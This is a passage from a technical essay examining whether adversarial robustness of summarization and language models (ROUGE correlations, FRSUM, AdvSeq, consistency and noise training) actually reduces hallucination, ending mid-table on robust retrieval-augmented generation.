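The following Pearson coefficients show how ROUGE-L and the attack success rate each correlate with the share of incorrect summaries. The signs differ because a high ROUGE score is good and a high attack success rate is bad.

| Points included | Attack success and errors | ROUGE-L and errors |
|---|---|---|
| All ten, pooled | 0.57 | −0.85 |
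| XSum, five systems | 0.99 | −0.98 |
| CNN/DM, five systems | 0.94 | −0.95 |
| CNN/DM without TransS2S | 0.68 | −0.52 |
| All ten, relative to each dataset's average | 0.87 | −0.74 |

Within either dataset, ROUGE scores predict errors about as well as attack success rates do. ROUGE predicts them clearly better in the pooled figures, but that lead is inflated by a difference between the datasets. CNN/DM has higher ROUGE scores than XSum (39.2 on average against 32.9) and far fewer errors. Subtracting each dataset's average removes this difference, and robustness then predicts errors better than ROUGE. However, that comparison somewhat understates how well ROUGE predicts errors, because it assumes that one more point of ROUGE-L goes with the same drop in errors on both datasets. The drop in incorrect summaries is about 2.4 percentage points on XSum and about 11.6 on CNN/DM.

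Two pairs of systems on CNN/DM provide only limited evidence. ROUGE ranks T5 and BERTSum correctly by error share and robustness does not, but their error shares are almost equal. BART and PEGASUS are more informative because Cao and Wang's annotators judged both on the same 150 articles. They found errors in about 37 of BART's summaries and 20 of PEGASUS's. The two systems have the same ROUGE-L score and nearly the same attack success rate, so neither measure can explain the difference. Something else about PEGASUS, possibly its pretraining, must contribute.

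ROUGE is calculated without the article, and it predicts faithfulness well only when one compares whole systems. Pagnoni and colleagues compared scores with human judgments for individual summaries. After they removed the average differences between systems and datasets, ROUGE-L had a correlation of only 0.13 with the judgments. It mainly detected information from outside the article and ungrammatical sentences, and did not detect wrong names, circumstances or relations. So when a single system writes two summaries, the one with the higher ROUGE score is hardly more likely to be correct. A general improvement such as better pretraining would explain the stronger link across systems if it raised both ROUGE scores and faithfulness.

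Nobody has published the corresponding check for robustness. It would compare how many errors one summarizer makes on articles where it fails the attack with how many it makes on articles where it withstands it. If robustness itself matters, the difference in errors should appear there too, even though size and pretraining are the same because only one model is involved.

### Holding ROUGE fixed

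A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities move together when a third is held fixed. To hold ROUGE-L fixed, one fits a straight line that predicts each system's attack success rate from its ROUGE-L score, and another that predicts its share of incorrect summaries from the same score. For each system, one then subtracts the two predicted values from the actual ones. The partial correlation is the ordinary correlation between these two sets of differences. If it is high, systems that are more robust than predicted from their ROUGE-L scores also tend to be more faithful than predicted.

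The result can also be calculated directly from the three ordinary coefficients. With *A* for attack success, *E* for errors and *R* for ROUGE-L,

r(*A*, *E* | *R*) = [r(*A*, *E*) − r(*A*, *R*) × r(*E*, *R*)] / √[(1 − r(*A*, *R*)²) × (1 − r(*E*, *R*)²)]

On CNN/DM, r(*A*, *E*) is 0.936, r(*A*, *R*) is −0.891 and r(*E*, *R*) is −0.951. The formula gives (0.936 − 0.847) / √(0.206 × 0.095) = 0.089 / 0.140, or about 0.64. The other results are very different:

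| Points included | Held fixed | Partial correlation of attack success and errors |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | ROUGE-L | −0.21 |
| XSum | ROUGE-L | 0.99 |
| CNN/DM | ROUGE-L | 0.64 |
| All ten | ROUGE-L and dataset | 0.78 |

The negative value comes from pooling, which again attributes the gap between the datasets to ROUGE-L. The other three values favor the hypothesis, but even the 0.99 for XSum is weak evidence that robustness adds something to ROUGE. Attack success and ROUGE-L correlate at −0.994 on XSum, so ROUGE-L accounts for about 99% of the variation in attack success, and no system is more than two percentage points from the fitted line. The residuals in the error shares reach 4.6 points, but chance alone could produce differences of about that size, since the error shares come from samples of 100 to 250 summaries. Replacing the two XSum error figures from Pagnoni and colleagues with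 the earlier ones from Maynez and colleagues lowers the partial correlation to 0.86, which is not significant with five systems (p ≈ 0.14). On CNN/DM, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.99.

More data of the same kind would not completely solve the problem, because ROUGE is a result of training rather than a cause, and only a rough indicator of how good a summarizer is in general. Holding ROUGE fixed may still leave differences in pretraining, since two systems can have equal ROUGE scores and very different pretraining, as BART and PEGASUS do. It may also hide part of a real effect if robustness makes a summarizer choose the right names and those names appear in the reference, because robustness would then raise ROUGE.

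### Larger models on a test of preference

Size is easier to examine because some developers release the same kind of model in several sizes. Tam and colleagues tested 23 models, including such families, on their FIB benchmark, which checks whether a model scores a faithful summary higher than an unfaithful one. The models had 1 billion to 176 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On XSum, accuracy usually increased with size within a family, but only slightly. In the OPT family, it rose from 69.7% at 1.3 billion parameters to 75.1% at 175 billion. GPT-J reached 75.4% with only 6 billion.

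Even the largest BLOOM model made mistakes that seem easy to avoid. One article reported that a prize for good governance in Africa had gone unclaimed for the fourth time in five years. BLOOM gave a higher score to a summary that said the African Union had announced the winner.

The benefit of size depends on the kind of unfaithful summary and on how one calculates the score. FIB's standard score subtracts how probable the summary would be without the article. Tam and colleagues also published results without the subtraction, and they tried other unfaithful summaries, including the original XSum references that they had needed to correct. For three of the OPT models, the faithful summary won in these shares of pairs:

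| Parameters | Against summarizers' errors, with subtraction | Against summarizers' errors, without | Against uncorrected references, with subtraction | Against uncorrected references, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 69.7% | 26.3% | 85.7% | 30.7% |
| 13 billion | 72.9% | 31.0% | 85.1% | 22.5% |
| 175 billion | 75.1% | 34.4% | 84.4% | 16.9% |

Without the subtraction, every OPT model scores the summarizers' errors higher in most pairs, probably in part because these are machine-written and have more predictable wording than the references. More surprisingly, the larger models do worse in the last column, and an example suggests why. An article reports that a British climber is missing on Fansipan, a mountain in Vietnam. The original reference calls it the country's highest mountain, which is true but not in the article, so the researchers changed the phrase to "a mountain".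 A larger model is more likely to have learned that Fansipan is the highest, which makes the unsupported wording more probable. Larger models may also be better at predicting the style of a journalist's original sentence. In either case, the subtraction removes most of what a model would predict without the article, and the effect of size disappears.

This matters for the attack by Wu and colleagues, which uses probabilities without such a subtraction. A larger model could do better on it because it has learned more about the news, and could add true but unsupported details to its summaries for the same reason. Increasing model size would then improve the robustness score without improving faithfulness in the strict sense.

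### Larger models writing their own summaries

Other studies count the errors in summaries that the models write themselves. Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), in *TOFUEVAL*, had professional linguists check summaries of news interviews and city council meetings, which five models had written. They conclude that larger models are not necessarily more faithful. Three of the models are sizes of the same system, WizardLM, with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. When the model had to summarize a main topic of the conversation, the linguists found these shares of errors:

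| | Interviews: wrong sentences | Interviews: wrong summaries | Meetings: wrong sentences | Meetings: wrong summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-7B | 29.1% | 49.6% | 21.3% | 35.6% |
| WizardLM-13B | 17.4% | 35.9% | 15.8% | 41.3% |
| WizardLM-30B | 14.6% | 35.9% | 13.7% | 31.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 19.6% | 42.7% | 17.6% | 33.0% |

The sentence figures show a clear benefit from size, since the largest WizardLM has half as many wrong sentences about interviews as the smallest. The figures for whole summaries are less regular. A summary counts as wrong if any of its sentences is wrong, so a model that writes longer summaries can have fewer wrong sentences but more wrong summaries. Vicuna has the same number of parameters as the smallest WizardLM but a third fewer wrong sentences about interviews. That reduction is most of what WizardLM gains by going from 7 to 13 billion parameters.

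These models are now old, but newer ones show a similarly mixed pattern. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, asked 13 models from three families to summarize several news articles about the same event. They rated the summaries with AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether a source supports a text. The smallest model in every family had the lowest score. Gemma 3 peaks at 0.450 with 12 billion parameters and falls to 0.436 with 27 billion. Qwen 2.5 peaks at 0.473 with 7 billion and falls to 0.429 with 72 billion. Llama 3 keeps improving with size, from 0.357 with 1 billion to 0.455 with 70 billion. Some of these differences are small, and no human checked the scores, so the declines among the largest models could come from the measure as easily as from the models. The results still show that more parameters don't always mean higher measured faithfulness.

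Size had a clearer effect in a study of computer code. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, counted how often 11 models recommended software packages that do not exist. This is hallucination in the sense of factuality, since there is no source document. Models with at least 70 billion parameters invented packages significantly less often than smaller ones (p = 0.00028). But the individual results show that size is only part of the story. The last three models in this table all have 70 billion parameters and come from Llama 3.1, and they differ in their later training:

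| | JavaScript | Rust | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11.4% | 28.8% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 24.4% | 18.0% | 25.9% |
| Dracarys | 20.4% | 15.4% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4.8% |

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 invents packages more often than the 8-billion version in two of the three languages. Nemotron has the same size and starting point as the 70-billion version, but in JavaScript it invents packages about a hundred times less often. Krishna and colleagues also found that models with better scores on HumanEval, a test of programming ability, tend to invent fewer packages. As with ROUGE in summarization, this is hard to interpret because a generally better model improves on several measures at once.

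### What the models learned from

The FIB results hint that training data affect faithfulness. Four of the 23 models, two versions each of T0 and FLAN-T5, were trained on XSum and CNN/DM among many other tasks. These four have the lowest scores on XSum, between 46.6% and 63.7%, while the other 19 score between 68.7% and 75.4%. Tam and colleagues suggest that the noisy references in XSum could be responsible, since a model trained on them learns to add unsupported details.

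A comparison with T5-LM-Adapt makes this more plausible. This model also comes from T5, and its larger version has about as many parameters as the larger T0, but it was not trained on the two summarization datasets. It scores 69.8% and T0 scores 46.6%, so neither size nor the T5 starting point can explain the gap. T0 also ranks the original, unsupported references above the corrected ones in about 70% of pairs, compared with only 18% for T5-LM-Adapt, as one would expect from a model that has learned to imitate such references. However, T0 was also trained on many other tasks, and any of them might have contributed. Without the subtraction in the score, the order reverses, with T0 at 33.0% and T5-LM-Adapt at 26.4%. One possible reason is that a model trained to summarize an article assigns unusual probabilities to a summary when there is no article, which distorts the amount subtracted.

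The same results allow a rough test of the robustness hypothesis on many more models than Wu and colleagues had. Some of the unfaithful summaries in FIB are references in which a program has replaced one name with another from the article. Resisting these is close to factual robustness. The standard FIB score, which uses summarizers' real mistakes, serves as a proxy for faithfulness. A few of the models illustrate the pattern on XSum:

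| | Faithful summary beats one with a swapped name | Faithful summary beats a summarizer's real error |
|---|---|---|
| T0 (11 billion) | 86.9% | 46.6% |
| T5-LM-Adapt (larger version) | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| BLOOM (176 billion) | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| OPT (175 billion) | 64.8% | 75.1% |

Across all 23 models, the correlation between the two columns is −0.78, so models that better resist swapped names tend to be worse at rejecting real errors. Most of this negative correlation comes from the six models based on T5. Among the 17 GPT, BLOOM and OPT models, none of which was trained on XSum, the correlation is 0.24, a weak positive link that could easily be chance. Counting every kind of artificial edit, including negated verbs and changed numbers, raises the correlation for these 17 models to 0.60.

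This shows that the direction of such a correlation can depend on the choice of models. Training on XSum seems to teach a model what a well-formed summary of an article looks like, which helps it reject a clumsy substitution, but it may also teach the model that unsupported details belong in a summary. The model can then become both more robust to mixed-up names and more likely to accept invented ones. These results do not refute Wu and colleagues, because FIB does not count errors in the models' own summaries, and the swapped names appear inside whole summaries instead of after a fixed prompt.

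Like XSum, the larger XL-Sum collection from the BBC website has noisy references. An earlier manual review found that 37.37% of its English summaries contained information that could not be inferred from the article. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025) compared XL-Sum's references with summaries from a range of systems, from a small version of T5 to GPT-3.5-Turbo. Every system was more consistent with the articles than the journalists' summaries were. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, which may have favored machine-written text. Still, the result suggests that a summarizer that imitates such references more closely may become less faithful as its ROUGE score rises, unlike the pattern in the five systems of Wu and colleagues.

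### Copying can look like understanding

A summarizer can also avoid errors by copying, but copied sentences can still mislead. On CNN/DM, the unfaithful summaries in FIB are sentences copied word for word from the article. In one article, airline passenger Oliver Minatel says a stranger tried to choke him. The extracted summary puts a sentence about Minatel directly before "the man kept trying to get out of his seat", so the victim appears to be the one causing trouble.

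The models almost always preferred such summaries. BLOOM favored the faithful summary in 72.4% of pairs on XSum but in only 9.6% on CNN/DM (9.2% in the paper's appendix). Size hardly helped, as OPT scored 8.1% with 1.3 billion parameters and 10.7% with 175 billion. The models favored copied text over the reference just as strongly when the copied text was faithful, so their preference evidently depended on the copying, and correctness made little difference.

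This preference can still reduce errors, because a copied sentence is usually true to its source. Pagnoni and colleagues found that the pointer-generator, a network that can copy words from the article, made errors on CNN/DM about as rarely as the pretrained BERTSum and BART. Other researchers had found that it often copies entire sentences on that dataset. On XSum, where a summary has to be reworded, 96.9% of its summaries contained an error, the same share as for TransS2S. Its good result on CNN/DM therefore owed more to the dataset than to any ability to report facts accurately.

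Copying may also explain why TransS2S, the easiest system to attack on CNN/DM, has higher FactCC and SummaC scores there than BERTSum, T5 and BART. It may copy more than they do, but this is a guess because Wu and colleagues did not report how much each system copies. Results for the 13 newer models in Huang and colleagues' study give the explanation only modest support. That study measured ROUGE-L against the source articles, so the score is a rough indicator of copying. Its correlation with AlignScore is 0.38, too low to be significant with so few models.

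### A study that could separate the causes

Separating robustness from its confounds would require models that differ in one respect at a time. Families such as OPT, whose members have different sizes but similar training data, would isolate the effect of size. To isolate the effect of training data, researchers could train copies of one pretrained model to summarize, some on the original XSum references and others on corrected ones. They could also train each summarizer several times with different random starting values. These versions would have the same size and data but may still differ somewhat in robustness, so comparing them would be the cleanest test of whether robustness itself matters.

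The attack would use only names and numbers that the article supports, and some of the wrong candidates would come from outside the article. Every model would then summarize the same articles. A single group of annotators would judge all the summaries without knowing which model wrote them, using one rule for true but unsupported details. The researchers would also record how much of each summary is copied. They could then calculate the partial correlation between attack success and errors, holding model size, training data and copying fixed.

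Five systems would be far too few. By the usual approximation, detecting a partial correlation of 0.5 four times out of five, with three other quantities held fixed, takes about 32 models, and detecting one of 0.3 takes nearly 90. Even these numbers assume that the models are independent, which models from the same family are not. At 150 summaries per model, the 32-model study would need 4,800 human judgments, a little more than twice the 2,250 summaries that Pagnoni and colleagues had annotated.

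## Does training a text model to be more robust make it hallucinate less?

Training a model to be more robust often reduces its errors somewhat, but the added robustness may not be the reason. Wu and colleagues built a training method, FRSUM, on their hypothesis. It removed about two fifths of the errors from one summarizer's CNN/DM summaries but hardly changed its attack success rate. Experiments on newer language models show that training can also make answers more stable without making them more accurate. In this section, "robustness" means factual robustness for FRSUM and input robustness for the other methods, except where a test uses irrelevant documents or harmful prompts.

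### What a training experiment has to show

Training one model in two ways keeps its size and pretraining the same, unlike comparing T5 with PEGASUS. If the two versions then differ in errors by more than chance would explain, the difference in training is the cause.

To support the hypothesis, such an experiment must show that the model became more robust, that it makes fewer errors on ordinary input, and that the first change caused the second. Causation is the hardest to show because training changes many things at once. Extra practice on names, for example, might lower the attack success rate and separately teach a summarizer to copy names more carefully. A useful control is a copy of the model that gets the same data and the same amount of training without the robustness part. Comparing several models also helps, because if robustness is the cause, the models that gain the most robustness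 should show the largest drop in errors.

Some of what researchers call adversarial training directly teaches a model the desired response to prompts that invite hallucination, so its success would not show that robustness in general reduces hallucination. The review *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends such training as a remedy and gives the example of a request to summarize the annual report of a fictional bank. Before training, the model invents a summary, and afterwards it replies that it cannot find the report.

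### How FRSUM trains a summarizer

To ordinary training on reference summaries, FRSUM adds a penalty when a wrong name or number from the article comes too close to the correct one. For a target span *s* and rivals *r*, the penalty at token *t* is

max over all rivals *r* of max(log P(*r*₁…*r*ₜ) − log P(*s*₁…*s*ₜ) + γ, 0)

The constant γ is the margin. The penalty disappears only when the target is at least e^γ times as probable as every competing token, because a difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. Suppose that γ is 1 and that the model gives the target, "Zac", a probability of 0.40 and "Sadiq" 0.45 (all three numbers are invented). The penalty is log(0.45 / 0.40) + 1, or about 1.12. If training changes the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.30, the attack on this token no longer succeeds, but the penalty is still 0.31 because "Zac" is only twice as probable as "Sadiq"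 and the margin requires a factor of about 2.7.

The method also disturbs the encoder, the part of the summarizer that reads the article. The encoder represents each token of the article as a list of numbers, its hidden state. FRSUM calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to these numbers would most reduce the probability of the correct span. It then moves the hidden states *h* a short distance in that direction:

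*h*′ = *h* + τ × *g* / ‖*g*‖

Here *g* is the gradient and τ is the length of the step. The step starts at zero and later grows by 0.1 with each pass through the training data, up to 0.5. FRSUM computes the penalty from the disturbed states, so the correct name has to stay ahead even when the representation of the article is slightly wrong. The complete training objective is

total loss = ordinary loss + η × penalty

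where η, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the penalty.

### Fewer errors, but almost the same attack success rate

Wu and colleagues applied FRSUM to four summarizers. The attack success rate fell and the FactCC score rose in all eight cases:

| | XSum: attack success | XSum: FactCC | CNN/DM: attack success | CNN/DM: FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransS2S | 53.1% → 49.6% | 24.2 → 28.5 | 48.0% → 43.3% | 83.3 → 83.8 |
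| BERTSum | 40.1% → 38.5% | 23.8 → 24.0 | 33.4% → 31.0% | 75.7 → 77.2 |
| T5 | 37.3% → 35.7% | 23.9 → 24.9 | 37.5% → 36.4% | 75.3 → 76.4 |
| BART | 26.7% → 24.3% | 23.6 → 25.5 | 29.0% → 27.5% | 80.7 → 83.2 |

However, the sizes of the two changes are not clearly related. On CNN/DM, TransS2S has the largest drop in attack success and the smallest gain in FactCC, while BART has the largest gain in FactCC with a drop in attack success of only 1.5 points. Across the eight cases, the drop in attack success has a correlation of 0.16 with the gain in FactCC and 0.37 with the gain in SummaC. With so few cases, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

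Human annotation gives better evidence on faithfulness, though only for T5. Two annotators counted the errors in 100 summaries from each dataset, and the table shows the averages of their counts:

| Errors in 100 summaries | XSum: T5 | XSum: T5 with FRSUM | CNN/DM: T5 | CNN/DM: T5 with FRSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity from the article | 24.5 | 20.3 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| Wrong circumstance, mainly numbers | 27.0 | 22.5 | 14.5 | 8.0 |
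| Information not in the article | 35.0 | 35.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Wrong predicate | 16.0 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Other | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Total, as printed | 103.5 | 92.5 | 30.0 | 17.5 |

The five error types for FRSUM on XSum add up to 94.3, but the printed total is 92.5. The 20.3 for wrong entities cannot be right, because an average of two whole numbers must end in .0 or .5. A value of 18.5 would fit both the printed total and the paper's subtotal of 41.0 for entities and circumstances together. Errors on XSum fell by 11% using the printed total, or by 9% using the sum of the five printed figures.

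On CNN/DM, errors fell by 42%. If we treat the errors as independent counts, this drop is about 1.8 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold for significance. The drop in entity and circumstance errors alone, from 27.5 to 14.0, is just above the threshold. The drop on XSum is only about 0.8 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

The result on CNN/DM is hard to explain by robustness, because T5's attack success rate there fell only from 37.5% to 36.4%. A straight line through the five systems in the original comparison gives a sense of scale. On that line, a difference of 1.1 points in attack success goes with about 3 fewer incorrect summaries in 100. FRSUM removed 12.5 errors per 100 summaries, roughly four times as many. (Counting errors is not quite the same as counting incorrect summaries, but most of the incorrect CNN/DM summaries by T5 seem to contain only one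 error.)

FRSUM may work for a reason other than making T5 more robust. It gives T5 extra practice on names and numbers, which might improve how T5 reads or copies them. The published comparison doesn't rule this out because it doesn't include a T5 given the same extra practice without rivals.

Another explanation is that the attack success rate leaves out much of the change. The rate doesn't measure how far the correct span leads its strongest rival, but the FRSUM penalty keeps widening that lead once the correct span is ahead. Robustness in the ordinary sense could therefore have increased a great deal while the rate hardly changed. Wu and colleagues could have checked this by reporting the average gap between the two spans before and after training.

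The paper also tests the two parts of the method separately on T5. On CNN/DM, the penalty alone lowered the attack success rate to 37.2%, and the disturbance alone lowered it to 37.0%. FactCC fell from the original T5's 75.3 to 74.0 with the penalty and 74.3 with the disturbance. SummaC rose slightly with the penalty, from 74.8 to 75.0, but fell to 72.9 with the disturbance. The paper concludes that each part works alone, but these CNN/DM scores don't support that conclusion for faithfulness. The changes are small and the scores are imperfect, but measured robustness improved in both cases while measured faithfulness mostly did not.

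### Other methods remove errors too

Other methods can also reduce these errors, and the same annotators judged two of them on T5. CLIFF, by Cao and Wang, uses contrastive training, in which a summarizer learns to distinguish correct summaries from artificially corrupted ones. ContrastSel leaves the summarizer unchanged and adds a classifier that picks the most faithful candidate from beam search.

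| Errors in 100 summaries | XSum | XSum: information not in the article | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 103.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 |
| ContrastSel | 96.5 | 40.0 | 22.5 |
| CLIFF | 97.0 | 38.0 | 20.0 |
| FRSUM | 92.5 | 35.5 | 17.5 |

ContrastSel removes a quarter of the errors on CNN/DM without changing any of T5's probabilities, so it leaves T5's factual robustness unchanged. CLIFF removes a third. FRSUM has the fewest errors, but its lead over CLIFF on CNN/DM could easily be due to chance. Annotators ranked FRSUM's CNN/DM summaries as the most informative in 42.5% of cases, compared with 40.0% for plain T5 and 26.0% for CLIFF, so FRSUM doesn't seem to avoid errors by saying less.

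Wu and colleagues did not report attack success rates for CLIFF. If CLIFF also lowered the rate, this would suggest that different kinds of training reduce errors by making models more robust. Otherwise, robustness would seem to be only one of several ways to reduce errors, or a side effect of the training.

### Facts from outside the article

None of the three methods reduced the number of unsupported additions on XSum. With FRSUM, the count went from 35.0 to 35.5, and with the other two it rose by 3 and 5. These additions are the most common type of error on XSum, which explains much of the difference between FRSUM's results on the two datasets. On CNN/DM, T5 made almost no errors of this type, and more than 90% of its errors were of the two types that FRSUM targets.

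FRSUM has this limit because it takes its rivals from the article, as the attack does, and never penalizes a name from elsewhere. Wu and colleagues note that they did not design FRSUM to handle the unsupported facts in XSum's references.

The method may even reinforce hallucinations. If FRSUM selects the unsupported £240,000 from the Michael Jung example as a target, the penalty pushes its probability above that of every number in the article, so the summarizer becomes more "robust" by learning to write an unsupported figure.

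### AdvSeq: keeping the output stable when the article changes

Largely the same group also developed a method for input robustness, called AdvSeq. After finding that small word changes in an article made BART's summaries worse, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Precisely the Point*, trained BART to resist such changes. AdvSeq alters each training example in two ways:

- It disturbs the numerical representations of the words, both in the article and in the summary so far. As in FRSUM, the gradient determines the most harmful direction.
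- It finds the words in the article that matter most for the summary and swaps them for words with similar representations, again choosing the swaps that most increase the loss.

The model then has to predict almost the same next words as before the change. AdvSeq measures the difference between the original probabilities P and the new probabilities Q with a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

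D(P, Q) = Σ P(*w*) log[P(*w*) / Q(*w*)] + Σ Q(*w*) log[Q(*w*) / P(*w*)]

The sums run over all words *w* in the vocabulary. Suppose an article is about one crashed aircraft, and the model gives "one" a probability of 0.9 and "two" a probability of 0.1. If a word swap changes these to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.88. If it changes them only to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence is 0.02. Training on this loss therefore rewards stable predictions, whether or not the original prediction was right.

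The swaps are also risky because words with similar representations can differ in meaning. In the paper's example of an attack on BART, "aeroplane" becomes "aeroplanes", which could reasonably change the summary. If the same happens in training, the model learns to ignore a real difference in meaning in its source.

The automatic scores for faithfulness disagree about the result:

| | XSum: FactCC | XSum: QuestEval | CNN/DM: FactCC | CNN/DM: QuestEval |
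|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 23.64 | 45.89 | 76.09 | 51.15 |
| FreeAT | 23.23 | 45.16 | 77.69 | 51.09 |
| FreeLB | 23.13 | 45.90 | 76.53 | 51.18 |
| CLIFF | 23.51 | 45.45 | 75.66 | 50.47 |
| AdvSeq | 24.67 | 47.61 | 72.43 | 51.50 |

On XSum, AdvSeq improves both QuestEval and FactCC scores. On CNN/DM, QuestEval rises by 0.35 points while FactCC falls by 3.66. Wu and colleagues trust QuestEval more, citing Cao and Wang's finding that it agrees better with human judgments. But QuestEval also rewards coverage, and AdvSeq's ROUGE-L score on CNN/DM rose by a point, so the small QuestEval gain could have come without any change in faithfulness.

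The FactCC score is also unstable. The FRSUM paper gives plain BART a score of 80.66 on CNN/DM, and the AdvSeq paper gives it 76.09. This difference between two versions of the same summarizer is larger than both the gain from FRSUM and the loss from AdvSeq. No human annotators compared the CNN/DM summaries, so the effect of AdvSeq on that dataset is unknown.

Annotators compared 100 of AdvSeq's XSum summaries with plain BART's and found AdvSeq more faithful in 27.0% of cases, less faithful in 19.5% and equal in the rest. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four. The result was clearer on WIKIPERSON, where the task is to turn a table of facts about a person into a description. AdvSeq was more faithful in 40.0% of those cases and less faithful in 19.0%. CLIFF, which had reduced T5's errors, did worse than plain BART on XSum in this comparison, with more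 faithful summaries in 16.0% of cases and less faithful ones in 25.0%, so its benefit may depend on the summarizer.

AdvSeq had less effect on dialogue. The model assigned higher probabilities to replies that agreed with the speaker's description, but its probabilities for contradictory replies hardly changed. According to the paper, this is because AdvSeq trains only on consistent examples and so doesn't teach the model to recognize a contradiction.

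FreeAT and FreeLB, two standard methods of adversarial training, brought no clear gain. Like AdvSeq, they disturb the word representations, but they train the model to predict the reference summary from the disturbed input and do not compare its predictions with the original ones. When Wu and colleagues removed the KL loss, which makes this comparison, from the version of AdvSeq that only disturbs representations, QuestEval on XSum fell from 47.82 to 45.90, almost exactly the score of plain BART. The gain therefore came from requiring the model to keep its predictions stable, which is close to what input robustness means, and not from exposure to disturbed input alone. This is better evidence for a causal link than the FRSUM results, although it rests on an automatic score and a single dataset.

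### Noise inside larger language models

Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) later tried a similar idea in *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, using models that answer questions without a source, where hallucination means a false answer. They added random noise to some of a model's internal layers during training, with a loss that rewards both correct answers and similar predictions with and without noise. They trained on 832 simple questions and answers, then used another language model to judge the answers to 208 new questions. They also trained a control on the same questions without noise.

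The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Reporting only the best noise setting would exaggerate the benefit, because that setting is known only after the test, so the table also gives the average of the four settings for each model:

| | Before training | Trained without noise | With noise, average | With noise, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 48.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 55.8 |
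| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 60.0 | 66.4 | 68.0 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 50.6 | 47.6 | 50.7 | 54.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 26.4 | 28.8 | 33.2 | 36.6 |

Noise raised the average for all four models by 0.3 to 4.4 points over the control. The model did better than its control in 12 of the 16 settings. For the larger Mistral model (7 billion parameters), training without noise increased the share of correct answers from 70.6% to 77.2%. The best noise setting reached 78.4%, so most of Mistral's improvement came from ordinary training. Another noise setting reached only 74.4%, below the result without noise.

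Accuracy also fell on some kinds of question. Mistral answered 63.5% of the questions about animals correctly before training and 34.1% after training without noise. After training with the best noise setting, it answered 43.6% correctly.

The control makes this experiment more informative than FRSUM's, but it does not completely isolate the effect of the noise, because the versions with noise also had additional loss terms that the control lacked. Khadangi and colleagues also tested the models on ordinary questions, so their results show fewer false answers but not whether the models became more robust.

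### Training on reworded questions

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, measured robustness directly. They first trained one model to reword factual questions so that the meaning stayed the same but another model was more likely to answer wrongly. They then used these difficult rewordings, together with the correct answers, to train Qwen3-8B. For the test, they generated eight rewordings of each question and kept those that had the same meaning:

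| Questions answered correctly | SimpleQuestions: before | SimpleQuestions: after | PopQA: before | PopQA: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a single rewording | 21.2% | 26.4% | 14.3% | 17.0% |
| In every rewording | 6.1% | 16.9% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| In at least one rewording | 38.3% | 35.4% | 24.3% | 23.0% |

The model became much more consistent. On SimpleQuestions, the dataset that supplied the training questions, the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording almost tripled. The share of individual answers that were wrong fell only from 78.8% to 73.6%, and the model answered fewer questions correctly in at least one wording. Training seems to have made the model more reliable on facts it could already sometimes produce, without adding many new ones.

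The published results do not include a control trained on the original questions and the same answers, so some of the gain may come from practice with this type of question. That would fit the smaller improvement on PopQA. The results also don't include the model's accuracy on the original wording before and after training, which is what the hypothesis is about.

### Rewarding agreement without showing the answer

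In these experiments, the models learned from correct answers as well as from disturbed or reworded input. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) comes closer to isolating robustness. It studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. Its method, Con-RAG, rewards the model when its answers to several rewordings of a question are similar. For questions that need a longer answer, the reward does not use the correct answer.

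The researchers trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on one of two datasets, ELI5 or Natural Questions, and tested it on both. Another language model judged how well the answers to different rewordings agreed, and whether the answers to the original questions were correct:

| Tested on | Trained on | Agreement between answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | no training | 62.8% | 74% |
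| ELI5 | ELI5 | 72.7% | 78% |
| ELI5 | Natural Questions | 69.5% | 74% |
| Natural Questions | no training | 53.2% | 61% |
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 59.3% | 59% |
| Natural Questions | ELI5 | 56.8% | 57% |

Agreement increased in all four cases, but accuracy increased in one, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in two. For this model, greater input robustness did not generally improve accuracy. However, a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, improved from 38% to 58% correct on ELI5.

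The paper suggests that agreement can help because a false answer is less likely than a true one to recur across different wordings and documents. But it acknowledges that the method can make a model consistently wrong.

On TriviaQA, a set of short-answer questions, rewarding only agreement raised the smaller model's exact-match score from 42.0% to 51.5%, but much of this apparent gain probably came from shorter, more uniform answers. Exact match requires the output to be the correct answer and nothing else. On a more lenient score, which accepts any output that contains the correct answer, the trained model reached 59.0%. An untrained version with a few examples in its prompt reached 58.0%, even though its exact-match score was also 42.0%. None of these scores measures whether the retrieved documents supported the answers, so they concern factuality more than faithfulness.

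### Training with irrelevant documents

Search results often include documents that do not help to answer the question. Robustness to them means that the model still answers correctly. Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, compared simple and complex ways of training for this. In the simplest, the model practises on a document drawn at random from the search results. Two more complex methods add a penalty to the loss. RAAT penalizes the gap in performance between the best and the worst documents, and IRM penalizes variation across documents. The average exact-match scores on four sets of questions were:

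| | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
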